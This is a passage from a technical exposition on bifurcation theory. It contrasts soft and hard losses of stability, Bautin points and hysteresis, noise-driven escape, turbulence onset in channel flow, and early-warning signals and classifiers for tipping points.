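where θ is measured from the horizontal and μ is the amount by which the motor's torque exceeds the greatest torque that gravity can exert. For small negative μ the pendulum rests just short of the horizontal. At μ = 0 this equilibrium disappears in a fold, and for positive μ the pendulum goes over the top and round, again and again.

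So the motion grows from nothing to a full circle at once. But at μ = 0.0001 each turn takes 444 units of time, and the pendulum spends 98 per cent of that within half a radian of its old resting place. At μ = 0.01 a turn takes 44 units, and the share is 83 per cent. If the torque drops below the threshold again, the pendulum returns to its old resting place, and it stops turning at the same value of μ at which it started.

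By the definition above, this boundary is dangerous. At μ = 0, a pendulum just past its target goes all the way round before it returns from the other side, so the target is unstable even though every state eventually returns to it. But the change is reversible, and Bautin's use of "dangerous" partly meant that it was not. The practical importance of the loss depends on what a single turn does to the system, since it might be harmless for a stirrer but ruinous for a crane.

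None of this follows from the local equation, which near θ = 0 is approximately μ + θ²/2, an ordinary fold. To see that the state will come back, one has to follow its path far from the target.

### Four properties that need not go together

A loss of stability that people call "soft" usually has four properties: the size of the change grows from zero, the new state is near the old one, reversing the parameter change reverses the loss, and only one outcome is possible.

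| Loss | Change grows from zero | Returns at the same μ | One outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supercritical Hopf | yes | yes | yes |
| Supercritical pitchfork | yes | yes | no |
| Pendulum in oil | no | yes | yes |
| Fold with a jump to a distant state | no | no | usually |
| Subcritical Hopf | no | no | not always |

The table has no column for nearness because nearness depends on the coefficients and on how much error the user can tolerate. Suppose that dr/dt = μr − cr³, so that the new cycle has radius √(μ/c), and that an error of more than 0.05 counts as failure. The system fails once μ exceeds 0.0025 if c = 1, but once μ exceeds 0.000025 if c = 0.01. If the operator can set μ only to the nearest 0.001, the first positive setting with c = 0.01 produces a cycle of radius 0.32, and the operator cannot observe the smaller cycles that the theory predicts. The operator sees a jump, even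 though the loss is still soft and turning μ back still reverses it.

A hard loss can also end close to home. Take

dr/dt = μr + r³ − 10,000r⁵

The cubic term is the same as in system B, so the boundary is dangerous. However, the last term stops the growth early, and just past the boundary the system settles on a cycle of radius 0.01. At μ = 0.01 the radius is 0.03, whereas the soft cycle of system A has a radius of 0.1. For every μ above 0.0002, this system is closer to its old target than system A is, despite its hard loss of stability. "Soft" describes how the error behaves as μ tends to zero, so the error at a particular value of μ has to be calculated.

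Whether the loss can be reversed depends partly on how soon the parameter is set back. When μ steps up to +0.01, system B takes about 196 units of time to spiral from 0.01 out to 0.1, and until then setting μ back to −0.01 returns it to the target state. The system makes 31 of its roughly 37 turns in that time, so an operator who is watching can still act during most of the escape. After the system has settled elsewhere, "irreversible" can mean that it returns only when the parameter goes back further than the value at which it left, as with the oscillators with hard generation. It can also mean that the system never returns, because its new state remains stable at every value the parameter can take. Thompson and Sieber leave both possibilities open for the climate, where a cut in carbon dioxide after a dangerous bifurcation would not restore the old state immediately, "or perhaps ever".

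The supercritical pitchfork is safe but has two possible outcomes, one on each side of zero. If μ goes down and up again, the system may end up on the other side. Thompson and Sieber state that safe bifurcations have a single outcome, which is true of their list because it covers systems without special symmetry, and a pitchfork needs symmetry. Any slight bias, such as a bend in the squeezed ruler, favours one side. The two outcomes are only 2√μ apart, so the choice hardly matters at first, unless something downstream depends on the sign of x.

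A hard loss of stability at a fold usually has one outcome, because the state leaves along a single path, on the side from which the unstable equilibrium came. After a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, which is also a hard loss, the state spirals outwards and can leave the neighbourhood at any phase of its rotation. If two attractors lie outside the neighbourhood, tiny differences in the starting state can determine which one the state reaches.

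### A parameter that keeps moving

All of this assumes that μ changes and then stays constant while the system settles. Neishtadt and Treschev (2021), in *Dynamical phenomena connected with stability loss of equilibria and periodic trajectories*, treat constant and slowly drifting parameters as separate problems. They ask whether the loss of stability is soft or hard when the parameter is constant, while the main phenomenon under slow drift is a delay in the loss.

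Kuznetsov warns that a drift in μ can make even system A look abrupt. Suppose μ starts at −0.1 and rises by 0.0001 per unit of time, and the initial deviation is 0.01. While the deviation is small, it shrinks or grows at rate μ. Over the 1,000 units of time it takes μ to reach zero, this rate averages −0.05, so the deviation shrinks by a factor of e⁵⁰, to about 2 × 10⁻²⁴. The target is unstable from then on, but the deviation has to grow by the same factor before anyone can see it, and it gets back to 0.01 only at μ = +0.1. In the next 50 units of time, while μ rises by another 0.005, the oscillation grows to more than 0.3.

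Slowing the drift does not reduce the delay in μ at a Hopf bifurcation. At half the speed, the deviation shrinks for twice as long before the boundary and grows for twice as long after it, so it still returns to 0.01 at μ = +0.1. At a fold, according to *Asymptotics of dynamical saddle-node bifurcations*, the delay is proportional to the drift speed to the power 2/3, so it tends to zero as the drift slows down. With the drift speed used here, dx/dt = μ + x² runs off to infinity at about μ = 0.005, while the soft loss only begins to show at about μ = 0.1, twenty times further past its boundary.

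Noise shortens the delay because it keeps a real system from getting within 10⁻²⁴ of its target. If small disturbances hold the deviation at about one millionth when μ passes zero, the deviation reaches 0.01 at about μ = 0.043. The cycle at that μ has a radius of 0.2, so the onset still looks like a jump.

The return sweep can also be misleading. If μ now drifts down at the same speed, the oscillation shrinks gradually and dies out close to μ = 0. A record of the whole sweep would show an oscillation that appeared suddenly at a clearly positive μ and disappeared near zero, as expected for a hard loss with hysteresis. To tell a soft loss from a hard one, the experimenter has to stop the drift at a small positive μ, give the system a slight push to shorten the wait, and see where it goes. At μ = 0.0025, system A settles on a cycle of radius 0.05, while system B does not settle.

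## The Bautin point, where soft loss turns into hard loss

Most systems depend on more than one condition, and l1 can change with any of them. In the oscillator with friction −(μ + bx²), l1 = b/8, so μ determines whether the target is stable and b determines whether the loss is soft or hard. If μ is the load on a machine, b might depend on its temperature or on how worn a part is. In the plane of μ and b, the stability boundary is the line μ = 0, and the loss there is soft where b is negative and hard where b is positive. Mathematicians call the point on this line where l1 is zero a Bautin point or a generalized Hopf bifurcation.

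At a Bautin point the cubic term no longer pushes the state either way, and the fifth-order term decides. (The direct effects of fourth-order terms cancel over a full turn, as those of quadratic terms do.) Suppose that the friction is −(μ + bx² − x⁴), so that very large swings always lose energy. Because cos⁴t sin²t averages 1/16 over a turn, the amplitude obeys dr/dt = μr/2 + br³/8 − r⁵/16. Rescaling r, μ and b gives the simpler form

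dr/dt = μr + br³ − r⁵

A cycle needs μ + br² − r⁴ = 0. This is a quadratic equation for r², with the solutions

r² = (b ± √(b² + 4μ))/2

Only positive values of r² correspond to cycles. The two solutions multiply to −μ and add up to b. If μ is positive, they have opposite signs, so there is exactly one cycle. If μ is negative and the square root is real, both solutions have the same sign as b. A small deviation from a cycle grows at rate 2r²(b − 2r²), so the cycle with the plus sign attracts and the one with the minus sign repels. The plane therefore has three regions.

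| Region | Target | Cycles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| μ > 0 | unstable | one, stable |
| −b²/4 < μ < 0, with b > 0 | stable | a small unstable one inside a large stable one |
| the rest of μ < 0 | stable | none |

For positive b, the two cycles meet at radius √(b/2) and disappear on the curve μ = −b²/4. This is a fold of cycles, the counterpart of the fold in which the pasture lost its grass.

### From a steep onset to a jump

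The table gives the radius of the stable cycle just past the boundary, for five values of b.

| b | Radius at μ = 0.0001 | Radius at μ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| −0.1 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.005 |

With b = −1 the system behaves almost exactly like system A. As b rises towards zero the loss stays soft, but the onset gets steeper, because the radius close to the boundary is about √(μ/|b|). At b = 0 the radius is the fourth root of μ, so doubling it takes a sixteenfold increase in μ. An operator who can tolerate an error of 0.05 can therefore overshoot the boundary by only 0.000006 at b = 0, compared with 0.0025 for system A.

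In this system, the loss is still soft at the Bautin point. At μ = 0 and b = 0 the equation is dr/dt = −r⁵, and the target attracts, though very weakly. A deviation of 0.1 takes 37,500 units of time to halve, compared with 150 in system A.

For positive b, the system jumps at μ = 0 to a cycle of radius √b. The size of this jump therefore also grows from zero as b increases, reaching 0.01 at b = 0.0001 and 0.32 at b = 0.1. At μ = 0.01, the radii for b = −0.1 and b = 0.1 are similar, and the difference between soft and hard loss shows only much closer to μ = 0.

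Hysteresis, the dependence of the present state on the direction from which μ came, occurs for μ between −b²/4 and 0. The width of this range grows much faster with b than the jump does. At b = 0.1 the jump is already 0.32 but the range is only 0.0025 wide, so an experimenter with coarse control of μ would see a jump and no hysteresis. Failing to find hysteresis is therefore weak evidence that a loss is soft.

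### A full sweep at b = 1

*Lecture notes #7 Nonlinear Dynamics YFX1560* (Kartofelev, 2024) works through the case b = 1, where the equation is dr/dt = μr + r³ − r⁵. Its two cycles have the following radii.

| μ | Unstable cycle | Stable cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.26 | none | none |
| −0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| −0.20 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | none | 1.005 |

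Suppose an operator raises μ in small steps from −0.3, giving the system a slight push at each step and letting it settle. The system returns to its target each time. At μ = −0.25 a distant cycle appears, but a system at the target is unaffected. The unstable cycle then shrinks toward the target, as in system B, and at μ = 0 the system spirals out to a radius of 1.

The operator now lowers μ. At −0.01 the target is stable again, but the system stays on the large cycle, at radius 0.99. At −0.10 the radius is still 0.94. The cycle disappears only when μ falls below −0.25, and the system then drops back to the target from a radius of 0.71. The operator has to lower μ by 0.26 to undo the effect of raising it 0.01 past the boundary. While μ is between −0.25 and 0, a push that left the state inside the unstable cycle would also end the oscillation.

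The system can also reach the large cycle without a jump. At μ = 0.01 and b = −1, it has lost its target softly and cycles at radius 0.10. Raising b to +1 makes this cycle grow continuously to radius 1.005, without any bifurcation, so the large cycle of the hard case is a continuation of the small cycle of the soft case. Restoring μ to −0.01 then makes the target stable again but doesn't return the system to it, and the cycle persists at radius 0.99. With μ held at −0.01, the system returns only when b falls below 0.2, and it then drops suddenly from radius 0.32.

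### Oscillations that start far from the target

The fold at μ = −0.25 does not affect how small deviations decay. They decay at rate 0.25 there, and more slowly as μ rises toward the boundary. This recovery rate is the same for every b, as it was for systems A and B.

Control theorists call an attractor hidden if its basin does not reach into the neighbourhood of any equilibrium. The large cycle is hidden while μ lies between −0.25 and 0, because the target is the only equilibrium and all nearby states return to it. People usually look for oscillations in a simulation by starting next to an unstable equilibrium and following the state. This method misses the cycle while it is hidden but finds it once μ is positive.

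When a hidden oscillation exists, local stability does not imply global stability. In this model, the inference is sound for negative b, because every state returns to the target whenever the target is stable. For positive b, it fails between the fold and the boundary. In control theory, Aizerman in 1949 and Kalman in 1957 conjectured conditions under which linear tests would guarantee that a controlled system returns to its equilibrium from any state. Both conjectures are false, and the counterexamples have a single stable equilibrium that coexists with a hidden oscillation.

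Just before the fold creates the cycles, motion slows near the radius where they will appear. This slowing, which Kartofelev calls a ghost, can warn an observer that the fold is near. At μ = −0.26 and b = 1, a system pushed out to radius 1 takes 26 units of time, or about four turns, to return to radius 0.5. With b = −1, it takes 0.7 units. Small deviations decay at rate 0.26 in both cases, so only a push roughly as large as the future oscillation reveals the difference.

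In a system with many variables, random large pushes are a poor way to find a hidden attractor, because its basin may occupy a tiny share of the possible states. It is often easier to follow an oscillation from conditions where it is not hidden. In this example, an engineer could let a simulation settle on the cycle at μ = 0.01 and then lower μ step by step, starting each run from the final state of the previous run. This traces the upper branch down to the fold. This method can still miss an oscillation that does not connect to the target at any setting the engineer tries.

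### The second Lyapunov coefficient

Of the two conditions that the Encyclopedia of Mathematics sets for an ordinary Hopf bifurcation, non-zero crossing speed and l1 ≠ 0, a Bautin point violates the second. Kuznetsov shows that the behaviour near it is nevertheless simple if another number, the second Lyapunov coefficient l2, is not zero. In suitable coordinates the distance from the target then obeys

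dr/dt = r(β1 + β2r² ± r⁴)

where the sign is that of l2. In the example β1 is μ, β2 is b and l2 is negative. For the three regions to appear in the plane of the actual parameters, these parameters also have to change β1 and β2 independently. If load and temperature affected both in the same proportion, varying them would only move the system back and forth along one line in the (μ, b) plane.

When l2 is positive, the fifth-order term drives the state outwards, and the Bautin point itself is dangerous. Near it, even a soft loss can soon be followed by a hard one. For dr/dt = μr − 0.1r³ + r⁵, the loss at μ = 0 is soft, and a small stable cycle grows from the target. But an unstable cycle surrounds it, and at μ = 0.0025 the two meet at radius 0.22 and disappear, after which the state grows without bound. This second, hard loss cannot be predicted from the sign of l1 alone.

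When l2 is negative, the two coefficients also give a first estimate of how severe a hard loss would be. If dr/dt = βr + l1r³ + l2r⁵, the jump has size √(l1/|l2|) and the hysteresis has width l1²/(4|l2|) in β. In the earlier example with −10,000r⁵, where the hard loss ended at radius 0.01, the hysteresis has a width of 0.000025.

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Codimension-two bifurcations*, higher-order terms can be dropped near a Bautin point without changing the qualitative picture, which is not true of some other two-parameter bifurcations. The entry lists hysteresis among the global phenomena that algebra at the equilibrium can predict. This qualifies the point about hidden oscillations. Eigenvalues can't reveal the distant cycle, but derivatives up to the fifth order at the target can, as long as the system is close enough to a Bautin point for the cycle to be small.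 The theorem doesn't give the size of that neighbourhood.

If l2 is also zero, a further nonzero coefficient determines whether the loss is soft or hard. In a pitchfork there may be no such coefficient, as the example in which a stable variable y follows cx² shows. Its cubic coefficient, c − 1, is zero at c = 1. At that value and μ = 0, every point on the curve y = x² is an equilibrium, so all higher-order terms are zero too. For c > 1 the loss is hard, and there is no large stable state for the system to settle into.

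### How hard the calculations become

The formula for l1 in two variables contains two products of coefficients. Kuznetsov's formula for l2 contains more than twenty, with derivatives up to fifth order, and includes g02, which drops out of l1. For systems with any number of variables, Kuznetsov's *Numerical Normalization Techniques for All Codim 2 Bifurcations of Equilibria in ODE's* derives formulas that software can evaluate using only the critical eigenvectors and the Taylor expansion at the target. BifurcationKit's *Normal form of the Bautin bifurcation* describes a routine that computes l2 and then predicts where the fold of cycles runs near the Bautin point.

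Evaluating l2 at one set of parameter values is therefore routine for a moderate model, but finding the parameter values at which l1 and l2 vanish is much harder. Golubitsky and Langford (1981), in *Classification and Unfoldings of Degenerate Hopf Bifurcations*, began systematically classifying the cases in which the usual conditions fail, by reducing each to a single scalar equation. Applying such a classification to a given model requires solving for its parameters. Zeng and Yu (2022), in *An efficient solution procedure for solving higher-codimension Hopf and Bogdanov-Takens bifurcations*, identify the tedious symbolic computation of the coefficients and the restrictions on the parameters as obstacles.

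Yu, Zeng and Han (2025) explain in *Determining codimension of Bogdanov-Takens and Bautin bifurcations via simplest normal form computation* why even two-variable models are hard to analyse. The codimension of a bifurcation is the number of independent conditions it requires, which is one for an ordinary Hopf bifurcation, two for a Bautin point with l2 ≠ 0 and three if l2 vanishes as well. It also limits how many small cycles can branch off. A model with five parameters could in theory have five such cycles, but parameters in biology or physics often have to be positive or stay within a range, which may reduce the number to four, three, two or one. Finding the actual number requires solving several polynomial equations in all the parameters at once, subject to these limits. General algebraic methods often fail at this, even with modern software.

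One of the models that Yu and colleagues study shows both how small such a system can be and how they get round some of the algebra. In rescaled units, prey X and predators Y obey

- dX/dt = X(1 − Y − eX)
- dY/dt = Y(−g + XY/(n + Y))

The model has only three parameters, e, g and n. Solving for the equilibrium level of prey gives a square root, which would spread through every later formula. The calculation avoids this by treating that level as if it were a parameter and solving for n, which appears only to the first power. Tricks like this depend on the form of the equations, so they may not work for a larger model.

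### Hysteresis in the squid axon

Hard loss can be tested in the laboratory on nerve cells. A resting cell holds a steady voltage, but a strong enough current makes it fire repeatedly, and its voltage then oscillates widely. The standard Hodgkin–Huxley model has four equations, which describe the voltage of the squid's giant axon and the gates that let ions through its membrane. *Self-Oscillatory Neuron-like Devices for Unconventional Computing Applications* gives an example in which the model's resting state loses stability in a subcritical Hopf bifurcation at a current of 9.780 microamperes per square centimetre, and firing starts abruptly at a large amplitude. As the current rises further, the amplitude shrinks, reaching zero at a supercritical Hopf bifurcation at 154.527 microamperes per square centimetre.

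One model therefore has a hard boundary at low current and a soft one at high current. In *Understanding neuronal dynamics by geometrical dissection of minimal models*, Borisyuk and Rinzel trace the two Hopf currents as temperature rises. The currents approach each other and merge at 28.85 °C, above which the resting state never loses stability. The two boundaries are thus parts of one curve in the plane of current and temperature. Along this curve, l1 varies continuously from positive at the low-current end to negative at the high-current end, so it must be zero somewhere in between, and the model has at least one Bautin point.

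The hard boundary has the same structure as the sweep at b = 1. Several modelling studies, including the bifurcation analysis in *Optimized Real-Time Biomimetic Neural Network on FPGA for Bio-hybridization*, find the same order of events, with the cycles appearing first at a fold and the jump following at the Hopf point. Borisyuk and Rinzel draw two predictions from this. First, a slowly increasing current should start firing only at the upper threshold, where rest becomes unstable, while a current switched on suddenly may start it anywhere above the lower threshold, where the cycles appear. Second, a brief pulse of current between the thresholds should be able to stop the firing permanently. In their simulations at 9 microamperes per square centimetre, just below the upper threshold, well-timed one-millisecond pulses of either sign did so.

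Guttman, Lewis and Rinzel tested these predictions on real axons in 1980. As Borisyuk and Rinzel recount, the experimenters bathed the axon in a low-calcium solution and slowly ramped the current up and down. The axon switched between rest and firing at a different current when the current was rising than when it was falling. They also applied a constant current just strong enough to cause repetitive firing, and found that a brief pulse of the right strength, at the right phase of the cycle, stopped the firing. The results agreed qualitatively with the model, so the model's 9.780 is not a measured threshold of these axons. They apply to axons in the low-calcium bath.

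The ramp alone could not have shown that the loss was hard, because a drifting parameter can make even a soft loss look abrupt and produce an apparent hysteresis loop. The pulse is better evidence because the current stayed constant. Past a soft boundary the resting state is unstable, so an axon returned to rest would soon have started firing again. If an axon stays silent under the same current that had kept it firing, both rest and firing are stable at that current.

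## How much margin is left before a hard boundary

A large enough disturbance can knock a system out of its target state before μ reaches zero, just as a brief pulse stopped the axon from firing. Systems near a hard boundary usually lose the target this way, because the basin of attraction shrinks to nothing while the disturbances stay the same size.

### How basins shrink

The distance left to the boundary is m = −μ. In the fold dx/dt = μ + x², the target can absorb a push of up to 2√m towards the edge of its basin. In the subcritical pitchfork and in system B, the edge is √m away in every direction. In all three cases, the distance to the edge shrinks slowly at first as m falls, which makes the danger easy to miss. When three quarters of m has gone, half of that distance remains, and it disappears over the last quarter.

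*Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping* (Sieber and Thompson, 2011) lists how the basin of attraction shrinks at each dangerous bifurcation that a system can typically meet when one parameter changes.

| Dangerous bifurcation | How the basin shrinks |
| --- | --- |
| Fold of equilibria or of cycles | on one side |
| Subcritical Hopf | completely |
| Subcritical Neimark–Sacker (an unstable two-frequency motion closes in on a cycle) | completely |
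| Subcritical flip (an unstable cycle of twice the period closes in on a cycle) | completely |
| Saddle connection (a cycle meets an unstable equilibrium) | from outside, around the cycle |
| Boundary crisis (a chaotic attractor meets the edge of its basin) | in a fractal pattern |

The pitchfork is missing from the list because it needs symmetry.

The direction of a disturbance therefore matters near a fold. In the grazing model, a drought can make the pasture collapse, but a sudden gain of grass does no harm at any herd size below the fold. Near a subcritical Hopf bifurcation, a disturbance in any direction is dangerous.

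### Escape by noise

Most systems receive small random pushes all the time, and occasionally several of them add up. Let σ be the strength of this noise, so that the pushes alone would carry the state a typical distance of σ√t in time t. In the subcritical pitchfork, dx/dt = μx + x³, the state then moves like a ball in thick oil on a surface of height

V(x) = mx²/2 − x⁴/4

because the downhill slope, −dV/dx, equals −mx + x³. The target is the bottom of a valley at x = 0. The two unstable equilibria, at ±√m, are hilltops of height m²/2 − m²/4 = m²/4. Halving m reduces the width of the valley by 29 per cent but the height of the hills by 75 per cent.

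Kramers' law gives the mean time that noise takes to carry the ball over a hilltop. In one dimension, as Berglund (2011) states it in *Kramers' law*, the time is 2π divided by the square root of the product of the two curvatures (at the bottom and at the top), multiplied by exp(2ΔV/σ²), where ΔV is the height of the hill. Here the curvatures are m and 2m in size, and there are two hills, which doubles the rate of escape. The rate is therefore

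(√2·m/π)·exp(−m²/2σ²)

and the mean waiting time is its reciprocal. With σ = 0.1, the wait is about 1.2 million units of time at m = 0.5 but only about 670 at m = 0.3. The target at m = 0.3 is still linearly stable, and small deviations from it still decay at a rate of 0.3.

The formula assumes that the noise is weak compared with the height of the hill. *Early warning of critical transitions* (Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact integral for the mean time to reach a hilltop. Extending the integral past the hilltop to infinity gives the mean time to escape for good.

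| m | Wait by the formula | Exact wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 0.3 | 670 | 740 |
| 0.2 | 82 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 37 | 31 |
| 0 | infinite | 16 |

The formula's accuracy depends only on the ratio of m to σ. The wait it predicts is about 10 per cent too short at m = 3σ, and below m = σ the formula fails completely, because it predicts longer waits as the hill gets lower. Berglund and Gentz (2008), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, attribute this kind of failure to vanishing curvatures, and both curvatures vanish here at μ = 0. They also derive corrected formulas.

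When noise is weak, the waiting times before escape follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of escape in the next unit of time is the same however long the system has gone without escaping. At m = 0.3, about one system in eight escapes within the first 100 units of time.

If μ drifts upwards, the probability that the system has escaped grows along the way. Suppose σ = 0.1 and μ rises by 0.0001 per unit of time, the speed at which the soft loss of system A became visible only at about μ = +0.1. Integrating the escape rate over time shows that half of the systems with the subcritical pitchfork escape before μ reaches −0.29, and nine out of ten escape between −0.37 and −0.23. At a tenth of that speed, half have escaped by −0.36. When μ rises more slowly, there is more time at each value for noise to cause an escape, so the system loses its target further from the boundary.

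Thompson and Sieber simulated the same effect at a fold. When their results are converted to σ = 0.1 and a drift of 0.00001 per unit of time, almost all escapes fall between μ = −0.09 and μ = −0.05. μ could reach the fold before the noise caused an escape if the drift was fast compared with the noise.

Noise does much less harm near a soft boundary. At μ = 0, the supercritical pitchfork is dx/dt = −x³, and its surface, V = x⁴/4, rises without limit on both sides. With σ = 0.1, the state typically wanders 0.22 from the target but never escapes. In the hard case at m = 0.3, it typically wanders only about 0.13, so a small spread around the target does not show that the margin is safe.

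### A constant bias

The subcritical pitchfork also assumes perfect symmetry. A constant bias h, such as a slight bend in the squeezed ruler, changes the equation to

dx/dt = μx + x³ + h

If h is positive, the target moves to the right and the unstable equilibrium on that side moves towards it. They meet where the slope of the curve, μ + 3x², is zero, which means at x = √(m/3). Putting this into the equation for an equilibrium gives h = 2(m/3)^(3/2), and therefore a fold at

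μ = −3(|h|/2)^(2/3)

For h = 0.01, the fold is at −0.088, so the margin lost is nearly nine times the bias. Reducing h to 0.001 moves the fold only to −0.019. Making the loss ten times smaller requires a bias 32 times smaller.

The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter derived this two-thirds power in a 1945 thesis on the stability of elastic structures. It helps explain why some thin-walled shells buckle far below the load calculated for a perfect shape, and why apparently identical shells buckle at different loads.

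In the supercritical pitchfork, the same bias causes no jump. The state moves smoothly to one side as μ rises, and for h = 0.01 it is 0.22 from zero when μ = 0. That offset may be more than the user can tolerate, but lowering μ brings the state back along the same path.

Bias and noise also reinforce each other. At m = 0.3 and σ = 0.1, a bias of 0.01 lowers one hill and raises the other. Most escapes go over the lower hill, so Kramers' law gives a mean wait of about 440 instead of 670.

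A moving target has the same effect as a bias. If the target moves at a constant speed r, the state lags behind it by w, which obeys dw/dt = −mw + w³ − r. This is the biased equation with h = −r. At m = 0.3, the system can keep up with a target moving at up to 0.063 per unit of time. Above that speed it leaves the basin, even though m has not changed and there is no noise. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this rate-dependent tipping and give examples based on the fold and the subcritical Hopf bifurcation. In their fold example, written with the distance m used here, the system keeps up only at speeds up to m, so the permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary.

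### Turbulence in a channel

Flow between two parallel plates can lose its target state well below the point where that state becomes linearly unstable. The target is smooth, or laminar, flow. The control parameter is the Reynolds number, which is the speed at the centre of the channel times half the distance between the plates, divided by the fluid's viscosity. Steven Orszag calculated in 1971 that arbitrarily small disturbances start to grow at a Reynolds number of 5772. But by 1982 Carlson and colleagues had seen turbulent spots persist and grow from about 1000 upwards, according to *Transition to turbulence in wall-bounded flows* (2016). *Hopf bifurcations to quasi-periodic solutions for the two-dimensional plane Poiseuille flow* (2011) cites two other experiments that found the transition near 1000.

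In *Experimental scaling law for the sub-critical transition to turbulence* (2011), Lemoult, Aider and Wesfreid measured how large a disturbance the flow in a water channel 20 millimetres high could absorb. Without deliberate disturbance, the flow stayed laminar up to a Reynolds number of at least 5500. They then injected water through four small holes in the upper wall. At a Reynolds number of 2830, jets at 17 per cent of the flow's centreline speed left the average flow profile unchanged, while jets at 28 per cent made the flow turbulent. Above a Reynolds number of about 2000, the minimum jet speed that caused turbulence, as a fraction of the flow's centreline speed, was inversely proportional to the Reynolds number. Below 1500, the jets could not sustain turbulence, although other experimenters had seen it there, so the measured margin depends on the kind of disturbance as well as its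 size.

Zammert and Eckhardt (2015) show in *Bypass transition and subcritical turbulence in plane Poiseuille flow* that the subcritical bifurcation at 5772 does not explain the early turbulence. The unstable waves that branch off at 5772 exist only down to about 2600. In their simulations, the turbulence at lower Reynolds numbers grows out of another wave, which appears in its own fold and never connects to the laminar flow. An engineer who calculated the equivalent of l1 at 5772 would correctly expect a hard loss there but could not predict the turbulence at 1000 from that result.

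Later work has moved the lower limit further down. Wu and Song (2026), in *Lifetime of localized turbulence in transitional channel flow*, simulated isolated bands of turbulence at Reynolds numbers up to 670. At 670, a band lasts almost 100,000 time units on average before dying out, where one unit is roughly the time the flow takes to travel half the channel's height. Earlier simulations they cite found turbulence that appeared to last indefinitely above about 700. Below that value, the flow eventually returns to the laminar state, but the wait may be too long for this to be useful in practice.

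In plane Couette flow, where the two plates slide past each other, linear analysis predicts no boundary at all. Frank-Shapir and Gluzman (2025), in *Stability analysis of transitional flows based on disturbance magnitude*, note that it is linearly stable at every Reynolds number, yet experiments and simulations typically find turbulence from between 320 and 370. (These values use half the difference between the plates' speeds.)

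### Why the usual warning signs look alike

People who monitor a system for an approaching loss of stability usually look for slower recovery from small disturbances, larger fluctuations, and greater similarity between successive measurements. All three result from a fall in the linear rate m. With weak noise, the variance of the state (the average squared deviation) is σ²/2m, and the correlation between measurements a time Δt apart is exp(−mΔt). For σ = 0.01 and Δt = 1, a fall in m from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the variance from 0.0001 to 0.001 and the correlation from 0.61 to 0.95.

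The cubic term does not appear in these expressions, so a clear trend in all three signs is evidence that some boundary is getting closer, but it cannot be used to tell whether the loss will be soft or hard.

The trend may also be too weak to notice before a hard loss. An observer who waits for the recovery rate to approach zero will usually wait too long. With σ = 0.1 and the drift in the earlier example, half of the systems have escaped by m = 0.29.

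The cubic term has a small effect before the boundary. At m = 5σ, it lowers the variance by about 6 per cent in the supercritical pitchfork and raises it by about 6 per cent in the subcritical one. This difference is hard to use directly because slightly stronger noise would also raise the variance.

### Nonlinear softening

The force that returns the state to its target is a better guide. In the subcritical pitchfork, this force at distance x is mx − x³. It grows at first, reaches a maximum at √(m/3) and falls to zero at the edge of the basin. Engineers call this softening, as in a spring that gives way when pulled too far. The supercritical pitchfork hardens instead, with a force of mx + x³. At m = 0.3 and x = 0.3, the force is 0.063 in the subcritical case and 0.117 in the supercritical case.

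(The words are unfortunate here, because softening accompanies a hard loss and hardening a soft one.)

An experimenter who can push the system can measure the force directly. For a climate record, Sieber and Thompson use the natural fluctuations instead. If p(x) is the share of time that the system spends near x, the height of the surface is −(σ²/2)·log p(x), apart from a constant. Near a fold, the softening valley is flatter on the side where the system would escape, so the state strays further and more often to that side and the distribution is skewed. Near a subcritical pitchfork, the valley softens equally on both sides, so a test for skewness does not detect the softening.

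Sieber and Thompson show the value of the extra information with two simulated records that have identical linear properties, one from a noisy fold and one from a linear process. Extrapolating the recovery rate correctly predicts instability at about time 320 for the linear process. But for the fold, the median escape time is 100, and the simulated system escaped shortly after 120.

They then applied the method to two real transitions. For the end of the last ice age, about 17,000 years ago, they used a temperature record from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica. The recovery rate showed no convincing trend before the transition, but the valley was softer on the warm side than on the cold side, and the climate did move towards the warm side. Three measures of this asymmetry lay far outside the range found in most of 500 simulated linear records. For the abrupt end of the Younger Dryas cold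 period, about 11,500 years ago, a sediment record from the Cariaco basin off Venezuela showed no significant softening.

One success and one failure provide little evidence for judging the method. The three measures all come from the same estimated distribution, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures. The ice-age result also holds only if the slow trend is removed coarsely. The measures showed no usable trend as the transition approached, and the nonlinear coefficient was too uncertain to give a probability of escape. Softening can therefore indicate the direction of a possible jump, but not how soon it will happen.

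### Classifying a boundary from its data

Several recent methods use machine learning to predict the kind of bifurcation from a record, but most do not separate soft from hard loss. The classifier that *Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (2025) takes as its starting point was trained on four classes: fold, Hopf, transcritical (as in the infection model dx/dt = μx − x²) and none. A record labelled "Hopf" could therefore precede either a small oscillation or a runaway one. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) estimates eigenvalues from data, but a fold and a pitchfork give the same eigenvalue reading. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that how the eigenvalues approach the boundary distinguishes steady-state bifurcations from Hopf bifurcations. As with systems A and B, eigenvalues alone cannot separate a soft loss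 from a hard one.

Sanders and colleagues fit dx/dt = μx + sx³ to a noisy record and use the estimate of s to classify the approaching bifurcation, with high values indicating a subcritical one. They tested the method on 100 simulated records of each kind for every combination of distance from the bifurcation and record length. They measure how well the estimates separate the two kinds by the probability that a randomly chosen subcritical record gets a higher estimate of s than a randomly chosen supercritical one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means complete separation.

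Converted to σ = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Length of record | Separation of the two kinds |
| --- | --- |
| 50,000 | nearly complete at m = 1 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | can approach complete, but only near the onset of frequent escapes |
| 100 to 500 | weaker |
| under 100 | below about 0.7 over most of the range |

The error rate also depends on where the user sets the dividing line for s, so these figures don't give it directly. As a rough guide, if the two sets of estimates followed bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.7 would mean misclassifying about 35 per cent of records, and 0.9 about 18 per cent.

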